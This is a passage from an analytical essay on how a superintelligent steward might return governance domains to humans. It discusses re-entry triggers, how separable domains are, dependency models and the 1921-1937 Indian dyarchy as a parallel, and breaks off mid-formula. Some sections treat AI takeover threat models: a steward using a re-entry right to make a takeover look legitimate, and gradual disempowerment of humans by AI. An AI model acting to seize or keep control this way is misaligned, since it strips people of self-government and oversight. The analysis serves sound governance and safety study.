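The other objection is that the right leaves people dependent on the steward's judgement. The steward would be deciding whether humans had failed at a job it used to do, and it could get this wrong even in good faith. If it wrongly took back half of the domains that humans were running well, the expected value in the example would fall from 4 to 1. Officials would also know that they might lose their domain if they displeased the steward, which could make them timid long before it took anything back.

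Some of this dependence would remain even after a final return, but a legal right can worsen the situation by making a takeover look legitimate.

Narrow triggers, which humans and the steward agree on before the handback, would reduce both problems. For a payments system, the trigger might be a failure to settle transactions for more than 24 hours. For public health, it might be deaths from a vaccine-preventable disease above a set number for two quarters in a row. A human court would confirm that the condition had been met, and the steward would have to return the domain within a year. Officials would be responsible for everything short of the trigger, so voters would deal with an ugly park or an unpopular syllabus. Observers could also check whether the steward had kept to the terms without assessing its reasons, which they may not be able to understand.

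The narrower such triggers are, the more failures they miss. No list will include every way a government can go wrong, and an epidemic that starts in a badly run laboratory may be out of control before the death count reaches any threshold. A court that takes a week to rule is also too slow to deal with a fault in the electricity grid. If the steward collects the figures used to decide whether a trigger has been met, people still have to trust it, so they would need some measurements of their own.

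Margondai and colleagues argue that responsibility should stay shared until humans have shown that their ability has returned, and only then pass to them. One way to apply this would be to start with fairly broad triggers and narrow them over several years as officials gain experience. People would also have to settle that timetable in advance, because if the steward could decide when humans were ready, it could keep the broad triggers indefinitely.

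## Separability: how far a domain can be governed on its own

A court can fairly blame humans for a failure in one domain only if the failure came from decisions made in that domain. If the steward still sets budgets and cuts hospital funding, leaving too few nurses, a rise in deaths is weak evidence against the health agency. Because domains are linked, bad decisions in one can also harm people in another.

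Every domain is linked to the others, since they all use electricity, money and trained people. But a domain can use a service without depending on every decision about it. A school needs power all day, but its syllabus doesn't depend on which power stations the grid operator runs, as long as the power stays on. Planners need to know how strongly and how quickly a decision in one domain changes results in another.

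### Nearly separate systems

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) describes "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Its example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, and every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. Early on, an observer can predict a room's temperature from its own cubicles. Later the observer also needs the temperatures of the other rooms, but one thermometer in each is enough.

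Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, restates two theorems that Ando and Simon proved about such systems. In the short run, each group behaves approximately as if the others did not exist, and the approximation can be as close as anyone likes if the links are weak enough. In the long run, outside influences shift each group as a whole, but the variables inside it keep roughly the same proportions to one another.

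The second theorem suggests a way to judge a domain that humans have run for a long time. Suppose towns run their schools for ten years while the steward runs everything else. Average attainment would by then partly reflect the steward's economic policy. Comparing towns would be more reliable, as long as that policy affected them all in much the same way.

People, unlike rooms, change their behaviour when they learn what others are doing. Simon still thought that most organisations were nearly decomposable, because an employee deals mainly with a few colleagues in the same department. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his account of social life significantly incomplete, because he never took up later work on complex adaptive systems.

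The strength of a link can also change under stress. Courtois analysed a shared computer and found that response times rose slowly with the workload up to a critical point and steeply beyond it. In government, how the police are run may matter little to a health agency until it has to enforce a quarantine. A trial in a year without such an emergency would then make health look more separable than it is.

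### A model with two domains

A small model shows how much the strength of a link matters. Let *x* and *y* measure how well two domains are doing. In each period, each domain's new state is a weighted average of its own last state and the other's, with weight *e* on the other:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)·*x*ₜ + *e*·*y*ₜ

*y*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)·*y*ₜ + *e*·*x*ₜ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

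*x*ₜ₊₁ − *y*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2*e*)·(*x*ₜ − *y*ₜ)

The gap between the domains is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2*e* each period. It takes about 17 periods to halve when *e* = 0.02, and about three quarters of a period when *e* = 0.3.

Suppose a period is three months and a human decision improves the first domain by 100 points. With the weak link, about 92 points are still in the first domain after a year, and 8 have moved to the second. With the strong link, 51 remain and 49 have moved. An evaluator who looked only at the first domain would see nearly all the effect with the weak link and about half with the strong one.

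A one-year trial of a weakly linked domain therefore mostly tests that domain, but it provides very little evidence about slow effects. In this model, the points end up evenly divided however weak the link is, and a weak link only delays that outcome. If a school board dropped statistics from the syllabus, exam results might look fine for years before the health agency found that it couldn't hire epidemiologists.

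The even split is partly an artefact of the model's assumption that effects never fade. If a tenth of every effect fades each period instead, the second domain receives 13 per cent of the total effect over all later periods with the weak link and 42 per cent with the strong one. Weak links limit the spread of short-lived effects, such as those of an unpopular festival, much more than the spread of lasting ones, such as those of a generation's poor schooling.

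### Speed and surprise

An average strength also hides how suddenly trouble can spread. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes four failures there that the operators could easily have handled separately. Together, the failures produced misleading signals. The operators responded as they had been trained to, and over half the reactor core melted.

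Perrow classifies systems on two axes:

- **Linear or complex interactions.** In a linear system, parts affect one another in an expected sequence that people can follow. In a complex one, feedback loops and shared components let small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw.
- **Loose or tight coupling.** A loosely coupled system has spare resources, time to delay and more than one way to do a job. A tightly coupled system has little of any of these, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

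Complexity and coupling are independent. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because a breach is easy to understand but impossible to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. Under the theory, banking and finance are complex and tightly coupled. Schools probably resemble universities, and parks are presumably linear and loosely coupled.

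Domains that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard for humans to govern because they need central and local control at once. They need central control because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to consult, but they also need local control because only the people closest to an odd failure can work out what is happening. Perrow found no clear way to have both, short of an expensive redesign. A superintelligence might be able to watch the whole system and every part of it at once. If so, humans would take on a dilemma that the steward never faced, which would widen the gap between its performance and theirs in these domains.

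Coupling depends partly on design, however. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers could use separation rules and narrow routes. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from systems engineering, calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic about how well people can manage complex systems. The steward could prepare for a handback by rebuilding stocks, giving each domain its own budget and restoring manual procedures. This might take a lot of work, because slack costs money and a steward that could coordinate everything perfectly would have had little reason to keep it. Domains might therefore be less separable at the end of a stewardship than at the beginning.

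Perrow's main cases are industrial plants, where a failure is hard to miss, while a badly run ministry can carry on for years. But his ideas have also helped explain failures among public bodies. *Accidents, Normal* recounts Lee Clarke's study of the dioxin contamination of an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York. The contamination had a simple cause, but the organisations involved then fought over who was responsible, how bad the risk was and who should control the clean-up, and one failed response led to another. A partial handback would create many new boundaries where responsibility could be disputed in this way, with humans on one side and the steward on the other.

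### What links one domain to another

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly proposed a widely used classification of links between infrastructures in 2001, and Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions in a course on health care. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Physical:** one system needs what another produces. A railway delivers coal to a power station and runs on its electricity.
- **Cyber:** a system needs information that arrives over a network, as a grid does when computers control it remotely.
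- **Geographic:** one local event can damage several systems because they are close together. A power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge don't affect each other, but both fail if the bridge burns.
- **Logical:** any other link, often one that runs through human choices. Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads and causes traffic jams.

The kinds of link overlap, and a link may run only one way. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) uses Rinaldi and colleagues' terms. A "dependency" is any link by which one system influences or relies on another, and an "interdependency" is a link that runs in both directions.

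The classification covers assets such as pipes and cables, so it captures technical coupling better than links between institutions. Most institutional links would count as logical. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) notes that several classifications include policy, procedural or societal links under a similar heading, and proposes ways to include them in risk management. Four shared resources deserve separate attention in a handback.

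Money is the most pervasive link between domains. A town council with full legal control of its schools can do little if the steward sets the grant that pays for them. Finance also linked the departments of Indian provincial government after 1921. Similarly, Simon thought economies were nearly decomposable, except that household consumption has strong ties to almost every industry.

Domains also affect each other through staffing, though more slowly. If the steward returned land use, schools and public health in the same year, all three might compete for the few people who could still manage a large organisation. All three handbacks could then fail, even if each could have succeeded alone.

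Information matters because whoever collects the figures influences what everyone else notices. A health agency that relies on the steward's disease surveillance may be fully independent by law and still respond only to the outbreaks the steward reports.

Of the links between domains of government, force is the one people depend on most, even though they use it least. A planning order or a quarantine works because most people comply, and some of them comply because an official could call the police. As long as the steward commands the police, humans need its cooperation for any decision that someone might resist.

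Technical links between domains can act within seconds, as in bank and grid cascades, but standards and contracts often make them manageable. For example, a grid operator can promise a school a steady voltage without knowing what the school teaches. Institutional links usually act over a budget year or a career, and they are harder to put into a contract because they affect what a domain's decision-makers can choose. A map of only the technical links would therefore make the domains a steward could return first look more independent than they are.

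### From a dependency table to clusters

A planner could summarise these links in a table. The scores below are illustrative guesses at how much a bad decision in the column's domain would worsen results in the row's domain within a year, from 0 (hardly at all) to 3 (severely).

| Results in ↓ depend on decisions in → | Parks | Schools | Health | Grid | Banking | Police and forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
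| Parks and land use | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| School curricula | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public health | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Electricity grid | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Banking and payments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Police and armed forces | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |

A row's total shows how much a domain suffers from other domains' mistakes, and a column's total shows how much harm its own mistakes can do to them. Public health has a row total of 6 and a column total of 3, so the people running it would often be blamed for problems that began elsewhere. The grid has a row total of 5 and a column total of 9, so it can do more harm to other domains than they can do to it. Strictly, separability depends on the row total, but a high column total makes a domain's mistakes more serious.

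The planner puts two domains in the same cluster if each scores at least 2 for its dependence on the other. This groups the grid, banking, and the police and armed forces, and leaves the other three domains separate. If the steward returned only banking, four scores of 2 or more would cross the boundary between human and steward control. Returning the whole cluster would reduce that to two, both for public health's dependence on the cluster. This is the reason to return a cluster together, since the people who run it can then settle most of their conflicts among themselves.

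Public health is a borderline case because it relies on the grid and the police much more than they rely on it. Courtois reports that Ando and Fisher extended the original theorems to this kind of system, in which influence is strong in one direction and weak in the other. In the short run, an analyst can ignore the weak influence. Humans could therefore take over public health with little risk to the cluster, which the steward would keep. But the health agency's results would depend a good deal on the steward's reliable power supply and police.

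The clusters depend heavily on the cut-off. If the planner requires scores of 3 in both directions, all six domains stand alone. If a score of 1 in each direction is enough, all six merge into one cluster. The right cut-off depends on how much interference people are willing to tolerate, which the table does not measure.

The result also depends on how the planner defines a domain. Courtois describes systems in which groups contain smaller groups, and the electricity grid is one of these. If substation siting had its own row, it would probably fall outside the cluster, and the steward could return it years before the rest of the grid.

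The one-year horizon matters even more. A bad history syllabus does almost nothing to the police or the banks within a year, so the schools column totals only 1. Over thirty years, schools educate the voters, police officers and bankers who run the other domains, so the same column might have the highest total in the table.

### The argument from gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to think that slow links of this kind matter more than fast ones. It argues that humans could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases have less effect.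 A state has less reason to represent its citizens if it lives on taxes from AI profits, and less reason to fear them if it no longer needs human soldiers and police.

The three systems also sustain one another. Companies can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, states regulate companies and shape culture, and culture forms the values people bring to voting and work. These links don't inherently favour human interests. A company could, for example, use its wealth to fund a campaign to protect workers or one to replace them.

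*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* criticises people who answer the gradual disempowerment argument one system at a time. An economist may expect the state to protect people from the economy, while a political scientist may expect culture to restrain the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems weaken as they depend less on humans, and each one that fails adds to the burden on the system expected to help. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) likewise argues that the harm would stay local if its mechanisms affected only one domain. In its scenario, governments focus on visible emergencies while people's role in the economy shrinks too slowly to attract notice. A planner who relied on one-year trials could also miss such a slow change.

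*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as special because it is the source of the values people use to govern the economy and the state. If that is right, schools are much less separable than they look.

Whether these links spread failure depends on what opposes them. Suppose each of three systems repairs a share *d* of its own damage every period and takes on new damage equal to a share *e* of the damage in each of the other two. If all three start equally damaged, the damage changes by a factor of

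1 − *d* + 2*e*

With *e* = 0.02, damage dies out if each system repairs more than 4 per cent of it per period. At 5 per cent, the damage slowly shrinks, and at 3 per cent it doubles in about 70 periods. The same weak links can therefore lead to recovery or collapse, depending on the repair rate. On this reading, Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that AI lowers *d*, because people who are no longer needed find it harder to force a correction.

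Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička thinks they neglect interpretation, organised resistance and differences between countries, any of which could slow or reverse the decline. English textile workers resisted by smashing power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have more recently gone on strike for protection against AI. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests a gentler correction, in which people who choose culture that helps them flourish gain status and others copy them.

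The objection shows that collapse is not inevitable, but it gives little reason to expect repair to succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Luddites also faced human soldiers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt. Copying people who flourish may also work poorly once an economy can do well without them.

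If the argument is entirely correct, no domain is completely separate over the long run, just as no room in Ando and Simon's building is. Humans may still be able to govern a single domain on its own. A school board can choose textbooks for several years without much interference, and evaluators can learn something from how well it chooses. The argument is a stronger reason not to treat such a success as permanent, or as protection against whoever controls the surrounding systems.

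The scenario also differs from a stewardship because Kulveit and colleagues describe competing companies and states that adopt AI because those that refuse fall behind, with nobody in charge of the result. An aligned steward would presumably notice the drift and try to stop it. But it could not make the economy need human labour again just by returning the schools, and people who ran their own schools, parks and clinics would still depend on the steward's goodwill to fund them.

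## A historical test: divided government in the Indian provinces, 1921 to 1937

From 1921 to 1937, the large provinces of British India had governments divided into two parts. Indian ministers, answerable to a mostly elected council, ran "transferred" subjects such as schools, sanitation and local government. The governor and an appointed executive council kept "reserved" subjects such as the police, the courts, land revenue and finance. Contemporaries called the system dyarchy, or rule by two authorities. It is one of the closest historical parallels to a staged handback, because its designers used stated criteria to choose which subjects to transfer first, kept the right to take subjects back and planned later reviews.

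This is still only an analogy. An aligned steward would serve the people it governed, whereas Britain had commercial and military interests in India, and Indians had never consented to British rule. The electorate was also tiny. The historian K. M. Panikkar, who had watched the new councils from the press gallery, reported in *The Working of Dyarchy in India* (1928, under the pen name Kerala Putra) that about five million people gained the vote, while the United Provinces alone had 46 million inhabitants. British officials also had more experience than the ministers, but this advantage was far smaller than a superintelligence's would be over humans.

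The difference in motives matters most for interpreting the evidence. Problems that arose because the rulers wanted to stay in charge are weak evidence about a steward, but splitting one government between two authorities also caused problems, and those could recur under a steward with the best intentions.

### Which subjects came first

In July 1918 Edwin Montagu, the British cabinet minister responsible for India, and Lord Chelmsford, the viceroy, published the plan behind the reforms. They wanted a committee to draw up a list of transferred subjects for each province, favouring departments where:

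- local knowledge and social service could contribute most
- Indians had already shown a keen interest
- mistakes might be serious but would not be beyond repair
- the need for development was greatest.

Allowing serious mistakes as long as someone can repair them is a test of reversibility. It is fairly bold because it doesn't require low stakes. Indian interest in a subject is close to what an earlier section called importance. The preference for departments in need of development doesn't match stakes, reversibility or separability. It favours areas that the old authority neglected, where even inexperienced ministers might do better. A competent steward would presumably leave fewer neglected areas.

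The list does not include separability, though Montagu and Chelmsford expected critics to object that government is a single whole, which two authorities answering to different masters cannot share. They replied that any stage between full British control and full self-government has to divide government somewhere, and that the alternative was to make the whole change at once.

They also considered dividing power by territory, with new elected councils running several subjects in smaller areas. They rejected one version because the areas were too small to take on much more later. They rejected a more ambitious version partly because two complete governments would operate on the same land with no easy way to settle their disputes. Ministers and officials in a single government would at least get used to working together.

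The transferred list excluded law and order. The Spectator (1918) reported that it also excluded land revenue, tenants' rights and other matters that deeply affected ordinary people, because the new councils might not represent those people properly. This worry was reasonable, since a council full of landlords might well rule against tenants. But leaving officials in charge of tenants' rights protected tenants only if the officials were on their side.

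*The Politics of Moderation*, Woods's history of the Indian Liberal Party, describes a rent bill that the government of the United Provinces introduced in 1921. The governor, Sir Harcourt Butler, regarded the landlords as "the only friends we have," and the bill hardly improved the tenants' position. Liberals, whose party included both Indian ministers, organised public meetings against the bill and walked out of the committee examining it. The final act was somewhat more generous but still gave tenants no hereditary security. An aligned steward would not need landlords as allies, so this failure is better evidence about colonial rule than about reserving a domain.

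### How Britain could take powers back

Montagu and Chelmsford wanted a right of re-entry because they doubted that anyone could divide the work of government cleanly. Provincial officials could intervene in a transferred subject over law and order, religious or racial disputes, or the interests of existing civil servants. The central government could intervene over defence, foreign relations, trade and matters affecting several provinces. If it was unclear which half of the government was responsible for a question, the governor would decide. These grounds for intervention were broad and mainly protected the areas that officials still ran. Officials could use them even if the minister had governed well.

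The plan dealt with bad government mainly through reviews. Five years after the new councils first met, the central government would hear applications to change a province's list. It could recommend transferring more subjects or, with London's approval, take back any that ministers had seriously mismanaged. After ten years, a commission approved by Parliament would consider whether any province was ready for full self-government and could also recommend taking subjects back. Further reviews would follow every twelve years.

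Parliament passed the reforms in 1919, but the law and its detailed rules differed from the plan. The right-hand column follows Kerala Putra's account.

| | Plan of 1918 | Act of 1919 and its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred subjects | A committee draws up a list for each province | The main ones everywhere are education, sanitation, local government, agriculture and industries, with many exceptions |
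| Money | Reserved subjects have first call, and ministers divide the rest | Both halves share one purse, and the finance department belongs to the reserved half |
| Review | The central government after five years, a parliamentary commission after ten | A commission may recommend extending, modifying or restricting self-government |

The exceptions greatly limited what ministers controlled. Sir K. V. Reddi, a minister in Madras, described his job to the Muddiman Committee, an official inquiry of 1924, as "agriculture minus irrigation." He also had no say over farm loans or famine relief, and he was responsible for industry but not for factories, electricity, mines or labour. Education ministers did not control schools for Europeans.

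Splitting a domain can make part of it, such as choosing a substation's site, easier to hand back to humans, but only if the parts work fairly independently. Nobody could fairly judge Reddi by the harvest, for example, because it depended on water that officials controlled.

Ministers also had less authority over their own subjects than the law implied. When a governor disagreed with a member of his executive council about a reserved subject, the council settled the matter by majority vote. But the governor dealt with ministers one at a time and could overrule them. Kerala Putra therefore concludes that governors had more control over transferred subjects than over reserved ones. C. Y. Chintamani, a minister in the United Provinces, complained that his governor had overruled him even on nominations to a library committee. Ministers also had no power over the promotion, transfer or discipline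 of the senior officials who worked for them.

Indian ministers lost much of their real authority through rules about staff and procedure, as well as through the lack of information that Aghion and Tirole describe. A steward could avoid the first problem by writing better rules.

### Departments without money

Under the plan of 1918, a province would first pay its contribution to the central government, then fund the reserved subjects, and leave ministers the remainder:

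*M* = *R* − *C* − *F*

Here *R* is the province's revenue, *C* the contribution, *F* the cost of reserved subjects and *M* the ministers' money. Suppose a province raised 100 million rupees, contributed 10 million and spent 60 million on reserved subjects, leaving ministers with 30 million. If a bad harvest cut revenue by a tenth, the ministers' budget would fall by a third, while spending on reserved subjects such as the police would stay the same. Ministers could raise new taxes with the governor's agreement, but they would take the blame for them.

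Montagu and Chelmsford knew that the transferred services were generally the ones that most needed to grow. They considered having a joint committee fix each half's share of the revenue for about six years, but decided that nobody could foresee a province's needs that far ahead and that resentment would build up until the next settlement. They relied instead on joint discussion of the budget and on the knowledge that a commission would later review everyone's conduct.

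The shared purse that Parliament adopted did not solve the problem. The finance department had to examine every proposal for new spending before it could enter the budget. Ministers' departments produced most of those proposals, so the scrutiny fell mainly on them. Executive councillors also learned before ministers did when money was left over, and could claim it first. Reddi told the Muddiman Committee that the finance department had blocked even cheap schemes that the legislature supported.

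The contributions made matters worse. Madras had to pay 34.8 million rupees a year and the United Provinces 24 million, together over 60 per cent of the total, and relief came only in 1926. Kerala Putra thinks this ruined the ministers' plans before they began. Woods describes a better start in the United Provinces, which had nearly 16 million rupees of extra resources under the same settlement. But that money soon went on pay rises for officials and on running the new system, so in both accounts ministers ended up with little to spend. In Bombay, ministers passed a law for compulsory primary education and then lacked the funds to carry it out.

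Elected councils had some financial power over reserved subjects. In 1922 the Bombay council rejected an entertainments tax and threatened to reject higher stamp duties, and the government agreed to cut its budget by 6 million rupees. But a governor could restore spending on reserved subjects if he certified that it was essential, a protection ministers did not have for spending on schools.

Kerala Putra blames a "permanent alliance" between the finance department and the reserved half, which an aligned steward would have no reason to form. But even a fair finance department would have had to weigh new schools against existing police stations, and refusing a new service is usually easier than cutting an old one. A steward that handed back the schools but kept the treasury would face the same choice, and its decision would affect how well the school board appeared to govern.

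### How the ministers did

Dyarchy began in bad conditions. British-led troops had massacred a crowd at Amritsar in 1919, and the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation and the country's strongest political movement, boycotted the first elections. Ministers therefore started without its support and had only three years before the next elections.

In the United Provinces, Butler at first brought ministers and executive councillors together to make decisions, and this worked well for about eight months. He later credited the ministers with "considerable administrative capacity." His successor consulted ministers and councillors separately, and by the end of April 1923 both ministers had resigned. The ministers' best-known law gave district boards more independence and the power to raise money for local development. The historian Hugh Tinker, whom Woods quotes, judged it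 badly constructed, and Woods adds that ministers had rushed it through. The law was a mistake, but of the kind the 1918 plan meant to allow, since a later council could amend it.

Woods considers Madras the only province that could claim real success. Its governor was prepared to transfer every department. Its ministers put the wealth of Hindu temples and monasteries under public supervision to stop trustees from treating it as their own. Kerala Putra argues that the British could never have done this, because they had promised to stay out of religious affairs and would have met universal opposition. In this area, then, the ministers could do better than the British from the start.

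The party that passed the law still lost heavily in 1926. Kerala Putra attributes the defeat to voters who held ministers responsible for everything the government did, including policing and revenue decisions that ministers could not influence. Divided control misled the voters who were supposed to judge ministers' performance.

The British suspended the reforms for a time in Bengal and the Central Provinces because the Swarajists, nationalists who had entered the councils to obstruct them, had made normal government impossible. These elected members refused to work a system that they thought gave them too little power. Neither suspension resulted from a finding that ministers had mismanaged schools or clinics. The narrow triggers suggested earlier for a right of re-entry, such as a rise in preventable deaths, would not cover such a refusal.

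Historians' verdicts depend partly on whether they look at power or influence. Kerala Putra calls the attempt to make ministers responsible to the councils an unqualified failure, yet praises the councils' laws and their effect on officials. In Bengal, the council passed 109 resolutions between 1921 and 1923, and the government acted fully on 51 and partly on another 29. Woods is more favourable, arguing that Indians gained considerably more influence over policy than their limited powers implied. He says ministers could generally get their way by threatening to resign, because governors needed the reforms to look successful. The threat carried less weight in the United Provinces, where the governor could replace Liberal ministers with landlords.

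The record shows that divided government was hard to run, but it is a poor test of the ministers' competence because they rarely controlled a subject, its staff and its money at the same time.

### Who judged whether Indians were ready

The British government started the main review early, and by late 1927 it had appointed a commission under Sir John Simon, made up entirely of British members of Parliament. The viceroy, Lord Irwin, argued that Indian members' wish for self-government would bias their view of India's readiness, and that long experience would bias British officials. Many Indians saw their exclusion as an insult and threatened a boycott. Kerala Putra warned that the commissioners might then hear mainly from officials and their supporters.

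His warning was reasonable, but the commission unanimously recommended that ministers take over law and order too, even though most provincial governments had opposed the transfer or attached conditions to it. A review by the outgoing power can therefore favour returning control faster. The objection to letting one side judge still applies, because Indians could not have corrected the commission if it had decided the other way.

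### From schools to the police

When Parliament debated the proposal on 20 March 1935, the Duchess of Atholl, who led the opposition to it, argued from the domains that Indians already ran (Hansard, 1935). She cited the Simon Commission's finding that education and local government had deteriorated, mainly because ministers and local authorities were pressed to appoint people by religion, caste or family. She argued that the same pressure would do far more harm in a police force that had to be impartial between Hindus and Muslims.

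Atholl's argument linked the schools to the police through a cause, patronage, that could affect both. A former inspector-general of police had testified that after the "mere talk of transfer", politicians were already coming to him every day to demand appointments. Other police witnesses feared a sudden collapse less than a gradual loss of morale and discipline, which a short trial could easily miss.

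The evidence from education was weaker than she made it sound. Kerala Putra, writing before the commission reported, had found no loss of administrative efficiency in the provinces. Even if schools had got worse, ministers had run them with restricted powers and little money, so a decline might not show how well they would run schools with full control.

Supporters of the transfer relied less on the record in education. Leo Amery, a former cabinet minister, conceded that Indian ministers had made many mistakes, but he thought most had risen to their responsibilities. His more direct evidence was that Indians had already supervised the police in several provinces, including a succession of Hindus and Muslims in Madras. Opponents replied that these men had been Crown appointees whom no legislature could dismiss, and that an elected minister in the same job would face much stronger pressure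 to help friends and punish enemies.

The government mainly argued that the police were too closely linked to the rest of government to be controlled separately. R. A. Butler, the junior minister for India, pointed out that disputes over schools, rents or water rates could turn into riots. A governor who kept only the police would have to suppress disorder without controlling its causes. An inquiry had traced the Cawnpore riots of 1931 partly to bad administration of education. The district magistrate directed the police in an emergency and also ran the district's general administration, so he would have to answer to the governor for one job and to a minister for the other.

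Amery added the example of Iraq, whose government tended to call in the British air force when its own administration caused trouble. This fits the earlier worry that people who expect to be rescued will try less hard to avoid needing it.

But transferring the police would put them and the army under separate authorities. Atholl noted that the Cawnpore riot had flared up within two or three hours and killed hundreds of people, and that magistrates could call in troops without consulting provincial headquarters. After the transfer, magistrates would answer to a minister and the troops to the governor-general, and she doubted that the two would co-operate as quickly. Another opponent asked why, if co-operation between departments was essential, an Indian minister could not co-operate with a British one who controlled the police. He suspected that the government privately expected no such co-operation.

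Sir Reginald Craddock, a former provincial governor, proposed keeping law and order in British hands for a few years, until the other reforms had shown results. The attorney-general, Sir Thomas Inskip, answered that ministers without control of law and order would have only illusory responsibility, because it affected the work of every department. If Inskip was right, the results Craddock wanted to wait for would again have shown how ministers governed without full control.

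The House of Commons rejected Atholl's amendment by 273 votes to 44, and the *Government of India Act 1935* became law that August. Dyarchy ended in the provinces in April 1937, when elected ministers took over the police and land revenue along with the other provincial departments, but Britain kept control of defence.

Under the bill as the Commons debated it, governors also had a special responsibility to prevent grave threats to peace, and could take over departments to fight violent attempts to overthrow the government. Atholl complained that in a religious riot or a peasant revolt, a governor could overrule or replace his ministers but could not run the police himself. Victor Raikes, another opponent, doubted that even a full takeover would help, because the police might be too demoralised to restore order by the time a governor stepped in.

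## Setting the order when the criteria conflict

Montagu and Chelmsford listed four features of a department that Indian ministers should take over early, but the list isn't enough to decide what to do with a department that has only two of them. An area of government can likewise meet only some of the three criteria for a handback. Most decisions about parks have low stakes, for example, but a council can damage a park in ways that last for centuries.

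The table below scores the six example domains out of ten on each criterion, and higher scores favour an earlier return. All the numbers are illustrative. The separability scores are ten minus each domain's row total in the dependency table, and the rest are guesses.

| Domain | Low stakes | Reversibility | Separability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks and land use | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| School curricula | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 |
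| Public health | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Electricity grid | 3 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Banking and payments | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Police and armed forces | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Parks lose points on reversibility because nobody can replace an ancient wood. The grid does fairly well because operators can usually restore power within days, although a badly placed power station may stand for decades.

### Three ways to combine the scores

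A planner could add up the scores, perhaps giving some criteria more weight. Another option is strict priority, which ranks domains on the most important criterion and uses the next only to break ties. A planner could also set a minimum threshold and return only the domains that reach it on every criterion. These rules produce different orders:

| Rule | Order of return |
|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | Schools, parks, grid, health, banking, police |
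| Strict priority for low stakes | Parks, schools, health, grid, banking, police |
| Strict priority for reversibility, then low stakes | Schools, grid, parks, banking, health, police |
| At least 5 on every criterion | Schools only |

A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a domain that scored 10, 0 and 10 would tie with parks, even though nobody could ever undo a mistake in it. The order also depends on the weights chosen. If low stakes count double, parks overtake schools by 29 points to 28.

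Under strict priority, no advantage on a lower criterion, however large, can outweigh the smallest difference on the top one. Ranking by stakes first puts public health ahead of the grid because of a one-point gap between two guessed scores, even though the grid scores three points better on reversibility. Ranking by separability first would move the police and armed forces up to fourth, because other domains' mistakes affect them less than their mistakes affect other domains.

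A threshold makes sense only if some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits and somebody knows where to set it. Lowering it from 5 to 4 would add parks to the domains that pass, and lowering it to 3 would also add public health and the grid. The rule doesn't rank the domains that pass, and it can halt a handback. But it shows planners what to fix. If a separate law protected ancient woods, the reversibility score of the remaining land-use decisions might rise from 4 to 7, and the steward could return them along with the schools.

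It seems reasonable to use a threshold for irreparable harm and weights for everything else, because people can recover from a poor trade-off among repairable losses. A planner could also add a column for how much people care who decides, which would partly answer the tokenism objection.

### Why the criteria are not independent

All these rules treat the three scores as independent, but the criteria affect one another. Stakes, for instance, depend partly on how soon the steward could step back in. In the earlier payments example, a loss of $1 billion a year would come to $250 million if the steward stepped back in after three months, and $5 billion if it did so after five years. A planner who estimates stakes this way and then adds a score for reversibility counts the same advantage twice.

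Separability also affects reversibility. Within a day, a failed payments system can stop firms from paying wages, and reversing the decision that caused the failure a week later won't undo the rent payments workers missed. In a loosely connected domain, a week's delay might do no harm.

The scores also change as the steward hands domains back. Banking's row total of 6 consists of 3 for the grid, 2 for the police and armed forces and 1 for public health. If humans already ran the grid, the police and the armed forces, only the 1 for public health would reflect dependence on the steward, and banking's separability from the steward would rise from 4 to 9. It would then be much easier to hold humans responsible for the results, though a power cut would harm the banks just as much as before. But every rule in the table puts the police and armed forces last, so a planner who follows any of them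 will have handed banking back before its score reaches 9.

After each return, planners therefore need to update the separability scores along with the stakes, and they should score groups of domains too.

### An order for safety and an order for learning

Someone who orders domains for safety wants early failures to do little harm, but someone who wants to learn early whether a full return can work at all may have to start with the domain most likely to fail.

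Economists have analysed a similar choice in research and development. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models a project whose sponsor pays for one stage at a time, can stop at any point and gets nothing until the last stage is complete. The main model fixes the order of the stages, but Roberts and Weitzman conclude that a sponsor who can choose the order should start with the stages that give the most information per unit of expected cost, to learn whether the project is worth finishing before spending much on it.

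A simpler version treats each stage as a test that humans pass or fail. Suppose a full handback requires them to pass in every domain, the results are independent and one failure ends the programme. Test A costs *c*ₐ and fails with probability *p*ₐ, and test B costs *c*ᵦ and fails with probability *p*ᵦ. The expected costs of the two orders are

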